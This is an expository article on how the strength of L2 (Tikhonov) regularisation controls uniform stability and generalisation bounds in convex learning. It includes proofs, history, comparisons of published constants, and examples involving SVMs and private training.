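# How the strength of L2 (Tikhonov) regularisation controls stability and generalisation in convex learning

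## What are L2 regularisation, strong convexity and stability?

L2 regularisation fits a model to data by minimising the model's error on the data plus a penalty proportional to the squared length of its weight vector. It is also called Tikhonov regularisation or, in linear regression, ridge regression. An adjustable number, λ, sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ gives short weight vectors and a looser fit, while λ = 0 removes the penalty. λ also controls stability by limiting how far the fitted weights can move when a single training example changes, and this limits how much worse the model can do on new data than on the training data.

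### The learning problem

A learner has n training examples z₁, …, zₙ, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. In the cases below, each example is a pair (x, y) of a feature vector x, whose norm is at most κ, and a label or number y to predict. The model is a weight vector w, and its score for an input x is the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, the weighted sum of the features. A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how poorly w performs on the example z.

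Two averages of this loss matter. The training loss, or empirical risk, is the average over the n examples:

Fₛ(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ).

The test loss, or population risk, is the expected loss F(w) on a fresh example from the same distribution. The learner can compute the training loss Fₛ(w), but the goal is a low test loss. For learned weights ŵ, the generalisation gap is F(ŵ) − Fₛ(ŵ). The excess risk is F(ŵ) minus the lowest test loss attainable by the weight vectors under consideration, often those of norm at most B. A small gap does not imply a small excess risk. A rule that ignores its data and always returns the same weights has an expected gap of zero, but its excess risk may be large.

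Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks weights that minimise Fₛ(w). Regularised ERM minimises Fₛ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² instead.

### Convex, Lipschitz and smooth losses

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph:

f(αw + (1 − α)u) ≤ αf(w) + (1 − α)f(u) for every α between 0 and 1.

In one dimension, the graph of a convex function is a single valley, possibly with corners or a flat floor, so any local minimum is also a global one. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves that applying a convex function to the output of a linear one gives a convex function, and that averaging convex functions does too. Training losses combine these two operations, so if the loss is convex in the score, the training loss is convex in the weights.

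Three convex losses recur in this theory. For labels y = ±1, the hinge loss max{0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩} is zero when the score ⟨w, x⟩ has the same sign as y and a size of at least 1. Otherwise, it increases linearly as y⟨w, x⟩ decreases. The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)) has a similar shape without the corner. The squared loss (⟨w, x⟩ − y)² is a parabola in the score. Counting misclassifications gives a step function, which is not convex, and minimising it over linear classifiers is NP-hard when none of them is perfect. The hinge loss is never below this step function, so a low average hinge loss guarantees few mistakes.

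Convexity alone does not make a problem learnable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show this with squared loss and a single weight, using n = 100 training examples and a tiny number μ, about 0.00005. Under the first distribution, every example is (x, y) = (μ, −1). Under the second, the example is (1, 0) with probability μ and (μ, −1) otherwise. At least 99% of training sets from the second distribution contain only (μ, −1), so the learner usually cannot tell the distributions apart. The best weight under the first is −1/μ, roughly −19,900. If the learner moves more than halfway from zero to that weight, its test loss under the second distribution is at least nearly 5,000, while a weight of zero gives a loss below 1. If it stops short of halfway, its test loss under the first is at least 1/4, where zero is possible. More data do not help, because the same problem arises with a smaller μ. Bounding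 the weight is not enough either, because very large inputs then cause the same problem. The theory therefore needs a limit on how steep or how curved the loss can be.

A loss is L-Lipschitz if moving the weights by a distance d changes it by at most L·d. In one dimension, this means its slope never exceeds L in size. As functions of the score, hinge and logistic loss have slopes between −1 and 1. Moving the weights by d moves the score by at most κd, so both losses are κ-Lipschitz in the weights. The slope of squared loss grows with the error, so no single L works on the whole line, but one does on any bounded range of weights and labels.

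A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes between any two weight vectors by at most β times the distance between them. Graphically, a parabola of curvature β that is tangent to the graph at any point lies on or above the graph everywhere else. A smooth loss therefore can't have corners, which excludes the hinge loss. The squared loss is smooth because its curvature is constant.

| Loss | Lipschitz constant in the weights | Smoothness constant in the weights |
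|---|---|---|
| Hinge | κ | none (corner where the score reaches 1 on the correct side) |
| Logistic | κ | κ²/4 |
| Squared | none in general; 2κ(κB + Y) for weights of norm at most B and labels between −Y and Y | 2κ² |

### Strong convexity

Smoothness limits curvature from above. Strong convexity limits it from below. A function f is λ-strongly convex if the line between two points on its graph clears the graph by a definite margin:

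αf(w) + (1 − α)f(u) − f(αw + (1 − α)u) ≥ (λ/2)α(1 − α)‖w − u‖².

In one dimension, the graph of a λ-strongly convex function has no flat floor and curves at least as fast as the parabola (λ/2)w². *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) uses an equivalent definition, in which f is λ-strongly convex if f(w) − (λ/2)‖w‖² is convex. Subtracting (λ/2)‖w‖² from the regularised objective leaves the training loss, which is convex by assumption, so the objective is λ-strongly convex for any data and any convex loss.

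The two definitions agree because the parabola meets the first one with equality. Expanding the square gives

(λ/2)‖αw + (1 − α)u‖² = α(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1 − α)(λ/2)‖u‖² − (λ/2)α(1 − α)‖w − u‖²,

and adding the ordinary convexity inequality for the training loss yields the strong one for the sum.

If the only training example is x = 1, y = 1 and we use hinge loss, the training loss is max{0, 1 − w}. Every w from 1 upwards minimises it, so ERM could return 1 or 1,000. Adding the penalty (λ/2)w² leaves exactly one minimiser, which is w = 1 if λ is at most 1 and w = 1/λ if λ is larger. Squared loss can also have many minimisers. With fewer examples than weights, the weights can move in some directions without changing any prediction on the training set, and the penalty adds curvature in those directions too.

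Strong convexity also says how fast the objective rises away from its minimiser ŵ:

f(w) − f(ŵ) ≥ (λ/2)‖w − ŵ‖².

The inequality follows from setting u = ŵ in the definition. The term subtracted on the left is then the objective at a point between w and ŵ, which is at least f(ŵ) because ŵ is the minimiser. Replacing that term with f(ŵ) cannot decrease the left side, which becomes α[f(w) − f(ŵ)]. Dividing by α gives f(w) − f(ŵ) ≥ (λ/2)(1 − α)‖w − ŵ‖², and letting α shrink to zero removes the factor (1 − α). Weights far from ŵ therefore have a clearly worse objective, and the stability theorem relies on this.

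### Stability

A learning rule is stable if a small change to its training set makes only a small change to its output. Definitions vary in how they change the training set and how they measure the effect, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that the definitions in the literature are not always comparable. Some involve deleting an example, and others replacing one. Some use the change in test loss, and others the change in loss at a particular point, and either can be a worst case or an average.

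Uniform stability is a worst-case notion. Write A(S) for the weights that a rule A returns on a training set S, and let S′ be the same set with one example replaced. The rule has uniform stability γ if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ

for every S, every replacement and every point z. No probability enters, so the bound has to hold for the most awkward data set anyone could construct.

On-average stability is the expected value of ℓ(A(S′), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ), where zᵢ is the example in S that was replaced to form S′. It measures how much higher the loss at zᵢ is, on average, when zᵢ is left out of training. The difference is large for a rule that memorises its examples. On-average stability is at most γ, and it equals the expected generalisation gap, so it is the more natural of the two notions for studying overfitting.

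A learning rule can be stable on average but unstable in the worst case. One-nearest-neighbour classification gives a new point the label of the closest training example. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, quote a bound from Devroye and Wagner on the average change in loss at a fresh point when one example is deleted. With 1,000 examples, the bound is about 0.0016. But deleting an example can flip the prediction at a fresh point right beside it, so the rule's uniform stability is as bad as it could be. Uniform stability also depends on the loss. If the loss just counts mistakes, it takes only the values 0 and 1, so the smallest possible γ is either 0 or 1, and 0 would mean that the data never affect any classification. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by analysing the real-valued score behind the classification, with a continuous loss.

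They also define uniform stability by deletion. Suppose deleting one example changes the loss at any point by at most β. If S and S′ differ in one example, deleting that example from each leaves the same n − 1 examples, so replacing it changes the loss by at most 2β. In what follows, γ always refers to stability under replacement.

### Where the two ideas came from

Stability was a concern in mathematical physics long before it was applied to learning. Hadamard recognised in 1902 that an inverse problem, which involves inferring a cause from measurements, is well posed only if its solution is stable. Tikhonov (1943), in *On the Stability of Inverse Problems*, considered how to infer the shape of an underground body from the gravitational potential at the surface. He proved that the answer is stable if the candidate shapes form a compact set (roughly, if they are bounded and not too jagged).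 The penalty that now bears Tikhonov's name does not appear in that paper. Thermopedia traces it to Phillips, who in 1962 selected the smoothest solution that fitted the measurements to within their noise, and to Tikhonov, who generalised the idea the following year in papers that include *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization*. In statistics, the problem was that least-squares weights become erratic when features are nearly redundant. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, developed a remedy that Hoerl had suggested in 1962, which adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix X′X, which holds the sums of products of the features. They proved that some positive constant always brings the estimated weights closer to the true ones in mean squared error. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, still introduces the method as a way to fix an ill-conditioned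 X′X. Work on the stability of learning rules began separately. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied classifiers that use only the k nearest examples, and showed that the mean-square difference between a rule's true error and its leave-one-out estimate is at most a constant divided by n. In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff connected this kind of stability to regularisation. They proved that λ controls the uniform stability of a broad class of penalised methods, including support vector machines and ridge regression, and used this to derive bounds on test loss.

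### What λ means, and the claim about it

Authors write the regularised objective in different ways, and a λ copied from one paper into another paper's formula can be wrong by a factor of two or of n. The convention here is an averaged loss and half the squared norm:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

| Source | Objective in the source | Equivalent λ here |
|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | average loss + (λ/2)‖w‖² | λ |
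| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | average loss + λ‖w‖² | 2λ |
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | average loss + λ‖w‖² | 2λ |
| Hoerl and Kennard | summed squared loss + k‖w‖² | 2k/n |

Some authors also put a half in front of the squared loss, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David do for ridge regression, which changes λ by another factor of two. The factor of n causes more trouble because it grows with the dataset. A ridge constant of k = 10 corresponds to λ = 0.02 with 1,000 examples and λ = 0.0002 with 100,000. Keeping k fixed while collecting more data therefore weakens the penalty relative to the average loss, while the product λn stays at 2k.

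The central result is that, for a convex, L-Lipschitz loss, regularised ERM has uniform stability of at most a constant times L²/(λn). When the results are converted to the same definition of λ and to replacing one example, the constant is 2 in Bousquet and Elisseeff's version for linear prediction and 4 in that of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the smaller constant means that replacing any one example changes the loss at any point by at most 0.02. Ten times the data, or a penalty ten times as strong, would reduce this bound to 0.002.

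## Why does an L2 penalty stop one example from moving the solution far?

Let S and S′ be training sets of n examples that agree everywhere except at position i, where S contains zᵢ and S′ contains zᵢ′. Their regularised objectives are

G(w) = Fₛ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² and G′(w) = Fₛ′(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

with minimisers ŵ and ŵ′. If the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz in the weights, ŵ and ŵ′ lie at most 2L/(λn) apart, and the stability bound with constant 2 follows.

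### The proof

Both objectives are λ-strongly convex, so each one rises by at least λ/2 times the squared distance from its own minimiser. Evaluating each objective at the other's minimiser gives

G(ŵ′) − G(ŵ) ≥ (λ/2)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖²

G′(ŵ) − G′(ŵ′) ≥ (λ/2)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖².

Now add the two inequalities. The right-hand sides sum to λ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖². On the left, the penalty on ŵ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the penalty on ŵ′, so both cancel. The losses on the n − 1 shared examples cancel in the same way. Only the losses on zᵢ and zᵢ′ remain:

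λ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖² ≤ (1/n)[ℓ(ŵ′, zᵢ) − ℓ(ŵ, zᵢ)] + (1/n)[ℓ(ŵ, zᵢ′) − ℓ(ŵ′, zᵢ′)].

Each bracket compares the losses of two weight vectors on a single example. By Lipschitz continuity, neither bracket can exceed L‖ŵ − ŵ′‖, so

λ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖² ≤ (2L/n)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖.

The left side grows with the square of the distance and the right side only in proportion to it, so the inequality fails once the distance is large enough. Dividing by λ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ shows where (if the distance is zero, there is nothing to prove):

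‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ ≤ 2L/(λn).

A second use of Lipschitz continuity turns this movement into a change in loss. For every point z,

|ℓ(ŵ, z) − ℓ(ŵ′, z)| ≤ L‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ ≤ 2L²/(λn).

So regularised ERM has uniform stability γ of at most 2L²/(λn). The bound on the weights is also useful on its own. Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*, call stability of the weights "argument stability".

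If the loss is differentiable, a shorter proof uses gradients. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) gives this proof for any λ-strongly convex regulariser. The gradient of G is zero at ŵ. Each example contributes a gradient of length at most L/n, so replacing zᵢ with zᵢ′ changes the gradient at ŵ by at most 2L/n. The gradient of G′ at ŵ therefore has length at most 2L/n. By strong convexity, that length is also at least λ times the distance from ŵ to ŵ′, so the distance is at most 2L/(λn). The hinge loss has no gradient at its corner, but the proof by function values applies to it unchanged.

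### What λ, n and L each do

λ supplies the curvature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces the instability of plain ERM to objectives that are flat near their minimum, where a slight tilt can send the minimiser a long way. Bounja, Laayouni and Sakat (2026), in *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability of non-unique convex Empirical Risk Minimization*, give an example with one weight and the loss ½(εw − 1)². The minimiser is 1/ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 hardly changes the loss at any moderate w, but it moves the minimiser from 100 to 1,000. Adding the penalty (λ/2)w² changes the minimiser to ε/(ε² + λ). With λ = 0.01, the same two values of ε give about 0.99 and 0.10.

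The number of examples matters because each loss has a weight of 1/n in the average. Replacing k examples instead of one multiplies the bound by k, giving 2Lk/(λn), and replacing all n gives 2L/λ. At the minimiser, the penalty's gradient λŵ balances the average gradient of the loss, whose length is at most L, so ‖ŵ‖ is at most L/λ for any training set. With L = 1 and λ = 0.1, every solution lies within 10 of the origin. Any two solutions are therefore at most 2L/λ apart, which independently confirms the bound for replacing all n examples, and replacing one example can move the solution by at most 1/n of that distance.

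L limits both how much exchanging one example can change the slope of the objective and how much the loss can change when the weights move by a given distance. Doubling L therefore doubles the bound on movement but quadruples the bound on the change in loss. Multiplying both the loss and λ by ten changes neither the minimiser nor 2L/(λn), so a value of λ means little without the scale of the loss.

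The bound on how far the solution moves uses the Lipschitz constant only for the two examples that differ. A shared example can have a very steep loss without weakening the bound, as long as that loss is convex. This helps explain why squared loss, whose slope grows with the error, needs a separate analysis.

### A loss for which the bound is exact

Take a single weight w, examples z = ±1, and the loss ℓ(w, z) = −zw. This loss is linear, so it is convex, and its slope is always 1 in size, so L = 1. If z̄ is the mean of the examples, the regularised objective is

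−z̄w + (λ/2)w²,

and its minimiser is z̄/λ. Flipping the sign of one example changes z̄ by 2/n and moves the minimiser by exactly 2/(λn). The loss at z = 1 also changes by exactly 2/(λn). Both match the theorem's upper limits, so no constant below 2 would hold for every convex Lipschitz loss.

The inequalities in the proof become equalities here for two reasons. A linear loss has no curvature, so all of the objective's curvature comes from the penalty. The old and new examples also have gradients of the maximum length pointing in opposite directions, so replacing one with the other changes the objective's gradient as much as possible.

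With n = 10,000 examples, of which 5,100 are +1 and 4,900 are −1, the mean is 0.02. Changing one of the +1s to −1 lowers it to 0.0198.

| λ | Minimiser before | Minimiser after | Movement, 2/(λn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

Making the penalty ten times stronger cuts both the movement and the minimiser itself to a tenth, so the movement stays at 1% of the starting value in every row. In this example, the penalty increases stability entirely by shrinking the solution. The theorem concerns absolute distances, which limit how much a Lipschitz loss can change.

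### Why published constants differ

The bounds in published versions of the theorem differ by a factor of two or more, partly because the proofs differ and partly because λ has different definitions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues obtain the constant 4 because they use strong convexity for only one of the two objectives. For G′ they use only G′(ŵ′) ≤ G′(ŵ), which holds because ŵ′ minimises G′, and omit the additional (λ/2)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖² that strong convexity would give. This halves the left side of the combined inequality and doubles the bound on movement to 4L/(λn). The linear loss shows that the extra factor of 2 comes from the method of proof. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, keep the constant 4, which makes little difference because their final bounds contain an unspecified constant.

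The theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also assumes that the loss itself is strongly convex. To apply it to a loss that is only convex, they count the penalty as part of the loss. This raises the Lipschitz constant from L to L + λB over weights of norm at most B. With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and B = 10, the constant doubles and its square quadruples. Keeping the penalty separate avoids this increase, because the penalty cancels before the proof uses Lipschitz continuity.

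Textbooks often give 2L²/(λn), which may not be the sharp result even though it looks the same. *Machine Learning 10*, a set of lecture slides (Garivier, 2019), gives this formula for the penalty λ‖w‖², without the factor of 1/2. The proof is again one-sided, and the constant becomes 4 in this report's convention, which includes the 1/2.

Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the effect of deleting one example, again with the penalty λ‖w‖². If the loss changes by at most σ per unit of score, then L = σκ and their bound is σ²κ²/(2λn). Converting to this report's λ gives L²/(λn). Replacing the example instead of deleting it doubles the bound to 2L²/(λn), which is the sharp value.

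| Source | Penalty in the source | Change to the data | Bound in the source | Bound for replacement with penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | λ‖w‖² | deletion | L²/(2λn) | 2L²/(λn) |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | (λ/2)‖w‖² | replacement | 4L²/(λn) | 4L²/(λn) |
| Garivier | λ‖w‖² | replacement | 2L²/(λn) | 4L²/(λn) |
| *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* | any λ-strongly convex function | replacement | 2L²/(λn) | 2L²/(λn) |

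When Bousquet and Elisseeff remove an example, they still divide the remaining losses by n. Someone who retrains on n − 1 examples would normally divide by n − 1, which is equivalent to keeping n terms and replacing the deleted loss with the average of the others. The bound for retraining is therefore the replacement bound, 2L²/(λn), rather than the deletion bound, which is half as large. This does not affect the conversion from deletion to replacement.

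The factor of two matters when computing a numerical guarantee. With L = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.002, the sharp constant bounds the change in loss by 0.1, while the one-sided proof gives a bound of 0.2. Reducing the one-sided bound to 0.1 would require twice as many examples or twice the penalty.

### The same proof with Bregman divergences

Bousquet and Elisseeff write their argument in terms of Bregman divergences. For a differentiable convex function F, the Bregman divergence from w to u is

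d_F(u, w) = F(u) − F(w) − ⟨u − w, ∇F(w)⟩.

This divergence is the height of F at u above the tangent plane to its graph at w. It is non-negative because F is convex. If w minimises F, the gradient term is zero and the divergence is F(u) − F(w). The divergence of a sum of functions is the sum of their divergences, and for the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² it is (λ/2)‖u − w‖².

Applied to the two objectives, these facts give an exact identity:

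d_G(ŵ′, ŵ) + d_G′(ŵ, ŵ′) = [G(ŵ′) − G(ŵ)] + [G′(ŵ) − G′(ŵ′)].

The right side reduces to the same four loss terms as before. The left side is the sum of λ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖², which comes from the penalty, and the divergences of the two training losses. Those divergences are non-negative, so dropping them leaves the inequality from the first proof. For a loss with corners, Bousquet and Elisseeff use a generalised divergence that does not require a gradient.

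The theorem's bound can be loose because the proof drops terms that measure the curvature of the training losses, which also limits how far the solution moves. If both training losses are μ-strongly convex, the solution moves at most 2L/((λ + μ)n), which can be far below 2L/(λn) when λ is small. For the linear loss, the dropped terms are zero, so the theorem's bound is exact.

The divergence form also extends to other penalties. Bousquet and Elisseeff apply it to a method that averages the predictions of many base models, with weights that form a probability distribution. The penalty is λ times the relative entropy between this distribution and a fixed reference distribution. Relative entropy is at least half the squared L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between two distributions, so it can replace squared Euclidean length in the argument. If the loss of every base model is between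 0 and M, deleting an example changes the averaged loss at any point by at most M²/(λn), which has the same dependence on λ and n as the bound for the L2 penalty.

### Where the number of features went

Both proofs use only distances, inner products and the value of L, so the result doesn't depend on the number of weights and holds even in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state their theorem in that generality.

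Kernel methods depend on this because a kernel k(x, x′) computes the inner product of two feature vectors that may have infinitely many entries, without writing them out. Bousquet and Elisseeff require only that k(x, x) never exceed κ². Moving the weights by a distance d then changes any score by at most κd. For the commonly used Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so κ = 1 even though the feature space is infinite-dimensional.

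The number of features can still affect the stability bound through κ. Suppose there are 400 features, each ranging from −1 to 1. The feature vector can then have norm 20, so κ² is 400. For hinge loss with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.002, the bound is 40. Scaling every feature vector to norm at most 1 reduces the bound to 0.1, but at a fixed λ it also makes the penalty heavier, because smaller inputs need larger weights to produce the same scores. A value of λ chosen for one scaling of the features is therefore not appropriate for another.

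### Support vector machines

The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear or kernel classifier that minimises average hinge loss plus an L2 penalty. Hinge loss is κ-Lipschitz in the weights, so the theorem applies with L = κ. Replacing one training example moves the weight vector by at most 2κ/(λn), and changes both the score and the hinge loss at any point by at most

2κ²/(λn).

With κ = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.002, the bound on the change in any score is 0.1. The predicted class is the sign of the score, so replacing one example cannot change the class of any input whose score is above 0.1 or below −0.1. Inputs with scores closer to zero may switch class. With λ = 0.0002 the bound rises to 1, and a change that large could bring the score of an input exactly on the margin, where the hinge loss reaches zero, to 0.

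An SVM can reach this limit, for example when every input has the single feature x = 1 and half of the 10,000 labels are +1 and half are −1. For weights between −1 and 1, the hinge loss is 1 − yw, which is the linear loss from earlier plus a constant. The minimiser is w = 0, and flipping one label moves it by exactly 2/(λn) if that distance is at most 1.

Most examples in a real data set influence the solution less than the uniform bound allows, sometimes far less. If a training example is classified correctly with a score above 1 in absolute value, its hinge loss is zero and stays zero for small changes in w. Deleting that example while still dividing by n leaves the minimiser unchanged.

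Users of SVM software should also check how it sets the penalty. A common form of the objective is

½‖w‖² + C Σ max{0, 1 − yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩},

where C is a positive constant that the user chooses. Dividing by Cn shows that λ = 1/(Cn), so a fixed C, like a fixed ridge constant, keeps λn constant, and the stability bound becomes 2κ²C. With C = 1 and κ = 1 the bound is 2 for a thousand examples and still 2 for a million. For the guarantee to improve with more data, C has to stay fixed while κ falls, which is unusual, or C itself has to decrease as n grows.

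Bousquet and Elisseeff analysed SVMs without a bias term, the constant b that many implementations add to the score but don't penalise, and left open whether their result could include it. A small example shows that no such bound holds in general when b is unpenalised. If every feature vector is zero and there are 5,001 positive labels and 5,000 negative ones, the training loss depends only on b and is minimised at b = 1. Changing one positive label to negative moves the minimiser to b = −1, which raises the hinge loss for a positive example at x = 0 from 0 to 2. Neither a larger λ nor a larger data set with the same near-tie would reduce this jump, because the penalty adds no curvature in the direction of b. The simplest remedy is to treat the bias as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1, and penalise it with the other weights. This restores the theorem and raises κ² by 1.

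All of these bounds assume that the solver finds the exact minimiser, and a solver that stops early adds an error of its own.

### Sensitivity in private training

Data privacy researchers call this movement bound the sensitivity. A randomised training method is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. Regularised ERM alone is not ε-differentially private, however strong the penalty, because it always returns the same weights for the same data, so two data sets with different minimisers can be told apart with certainty. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, add random noise to the learned weights, scaled to the sensitivity. For a differentiable loss with L = 1, they show that replacing one record moves the minimiser by at most 2/(λn), which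 is again the sharp constant. They then draw a noise vector b with probability density proportional to exp(−(λnε/2)‖b‖). Shifting this distribution by 2/(λn) changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. A stronger penalty or more data therefore allows less noise. The average length of the noise vector is 2d/(λnε), so unlike the stability bound, it grows with the number of weights d. With n = 10,000, λ = 0.002, ε = 1 and 50 weights, one record can move the solution by at most 0.1, while the noise has an average length of 5. Chaudhuri and colleagues also propose adding a random linear term to the objective before minimising it, which generally gave more accurate classifiers in their experiments than adding noise afterwards.

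## How does a stable solution give a bound on test loss?

A stable solution has a small expected generalisation gap because training examples and fresh examples come from the same distribution. They differ only in whether the learner has trained on them.

### The expected gap equals on-average stability

Draw n + 1 examples independently from the distribution: a training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and one more example z′. Let S′ be the training set with z′ in place of zᵢ. The test loss of A(S) is its expected loss on z′, so

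E[F(A(S))] = E[ℓ(A(S), z′)].

Now exchange the names of zᵢ and z′. All n + 1 examples have the same distribution and are independent, so no expectation changes. The exchange turns S into S′ and z′ into zᵢ, which gives

E[ℓ(A(S), z′)] = E[ℓ(A(S′), zᵢ)].

Both sides are the expected loss at an example outside the training set. This holds for every position i, so we can average over the positions and subtract the expected training loss:

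E[F(A(S)) − Fₛ(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(A(S′), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)].

The left side is the expected gap, and the right side is on-average stability. If the rule ignores the order of its examples, all n terms are equal. Each term is at most γ, so the expected gap is also at most γ. For regularised ERM with a convex L-Lipschitz loss, this gives a bound of 2L²/(λn). Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the same identity by renaming the examples in the training loss instead of the test loss. Bounding the expected gap by γ requires neither convexity nor a bounded loss, and it works in any dimension.

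For regularised ERM, renaming also gives a lower bound. The proof of the stability theorem showed that λ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖² is at most 1/n times the sum of two brackets, each comparing the losses of ŵ and ŵ′ on one of the exchanged examples. When the replacement is a fresh example, each bracket has an expectation equal to the expected gap. Hence

expected gap ≥ (λn/2) E‖ŵ − ŵ′‖².

The expected gap of regularised ERM is therefore never negative. It is zero only if replacing an example with a fresh one almost never changes the solution.

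### An example where the expected gap is exactly 1/(λn)

The gap could be much smaller than the upper bound of 2L²/(λn), so the bound alone does not prove that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/(λn). For the signed loss −zw from the previous section, whose minimiser is z̄/λ, the gap does shrink at this rate, because its expected value over independent samples is Var(z)/(λn).

Suppose the signs are fair, so that +1 and −1 are equally likely. Every weight then has a test loss of zero, and there is nothing to learn. The training loss at the minimiser is −z̄ · z̄/λ, so the gap is z̄²/λ. The mean of n fair signs has variance 1/n, so the expected gap is exactly

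1/(λn).

Doubling either λ or n halves the expected gap between test and training loss. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.02, the expected gap is 0.005, and all of it arises because the learner has overfitted to a chance imbalance in the signs.

The uniform stability of this rule is 2/(λn), twice the expected gap, because a fresh sign matches the one it replaces half the time and the replacement then changes nothing. If the signs have mean m instead of zero, the expected gap is (1 − m²)/(λn), where 1 − m² is the variance of the signs. The gap therefore shrinks as the data become less variable, and it disappears when m = 1, since every training set is then the same.

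### From the average to a single training run

A learner normally trains on only one data set, and a small expected gap does not guarantee a small gap on that set, because positive gaps on some sets can cancel negative gaps on others. For example, a rule that always returns the same weights has γ = 0 and an expected gap of zero. If the loss of those weights on a fresh example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the test loss is 0.5, but with 100 training examples the training loss differs from it by at least 0.1 in about 6% of runs.

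Markov's inequality is the usual way to turn an expectation into a probability. A non-negative quantity exceeds t with probability at most its mean divided by t. Feldman and Vondrák (2018) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that the inequality does not apply to the gap, which can be negative. They add that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided this problem for empirical risk minimisers by bounding the expected absolute value of the gap by a constant times γ + 1/√n. Markov's inequality then applies, but the bound has to be divided by the failure probability δ, so a guarantee that fails in at most 1% of runs is a hundred times as large as the bound on the average absolute gap.

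In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's inequality to obtain a much milder dependence on δ. The inequality applies to a function f of n independent variables. If replacing any one variable changes f by at most c, then f exceeds its mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2ε²/(nc²)).

To apply it to the gap, assume that the loss always lies between 0 and 1 (for a different range, the bounds rescale) and replace one training example. The test loss changes by at most γ. In the training loss, the n − 1 shared examples together contribute a change of at most γ, and the replaced example contributes at most 1/n. The gap therefore changes by at most c = 2γ + 1/n. Its mean is at most γ. Setting the probability in McDiarmid's inequality equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

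gap ≤ γ + (2γn + 1)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This is Theorem 12 of Bousquet and Elisseeff, converted from deletion to replacement stability. The failure probability δ now enters only through the square root of a logarithm, so reducing it from 1% to one in a million less than doubles the bound. But the stability term is larger by a factor of order √n, having grown from γ in the bound on the average to roughly γ√(2n ln(1/δ)).

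Hinge loss has no upper limit, so the theorem does not cover it directly. Bousquet and Elisseeff train the SVM with hinge loss but measure its gap with a version clipped at 1, which equals 1 whenever the score has the wrong sign. The clipped loss is not convex, but only the loss that the learner minimises has to be. The loss used for measurement must be Lipschitz and bounded. The average clipped loss is never below the error rate, so the theorem bounds the SVM's error rate on new data by its clipped training loss plus the terms above, with γ = 2κ²/(λn).

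### Removing the factor √n

The factor √n matters at the penalty strengths people want to use. γ is of order 1/n only if λ stays fixed as n grows, and the stability term then falls as 1/√n, like ordinary sampling error. But regularised ERM achieves its best guarantee on test loss when γ is of order 1/√n (derived in the next section), and the stability term then does not shrink as n grows.

McDiarmid's inequality uses only the size of each change, not the fact that the gap is close to an average of n terms that each have mean zero. The ith term, gᵢ, is defined by retraining with a fresh example in place of zᵢ. It is the test loss of the resulting weights minus their loss at zᵢ, averaged over the choice of fresh example.

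- Retraining changes the test loss and the loss at zᵢ by at most γ each, so the average of the gᵢ is within 2γ of the gap.
- The retrained weights do not depend on zᵢ. Given the other examples, gᵢ therefore has mean zero.
- Replacing any other example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2γ.

If the gᵢ were independent, their average would have a typical size of at most 1/√n. They are nearly so. In the mean square of their average, the n squared terms contribute at most 1/n in total. A product gᵢgⱼ would have mean zero if gᵢ did not depend on zⱼ, or if gⱼ did not depend on zᵢ. What remains comes only from the parts that do depend on each other's example, and each of those is at most 2γ in size, so the mean of gᵢgⱼ is at most 4γ². Adding back the difference of 2γ between the gap and the average gives

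E[gap²] ≤ 16γ² + 2/n,

the bound that Feldman and Vondrák proved in 2018. Up to constants, the typical size of the gap is therefore γ + 1/√n, without the extra factor of √n. Bousquet and Elisseeff's corresponding bound was 3γ + 1/(2n), which is much larger when γ is between 1/n and 1.

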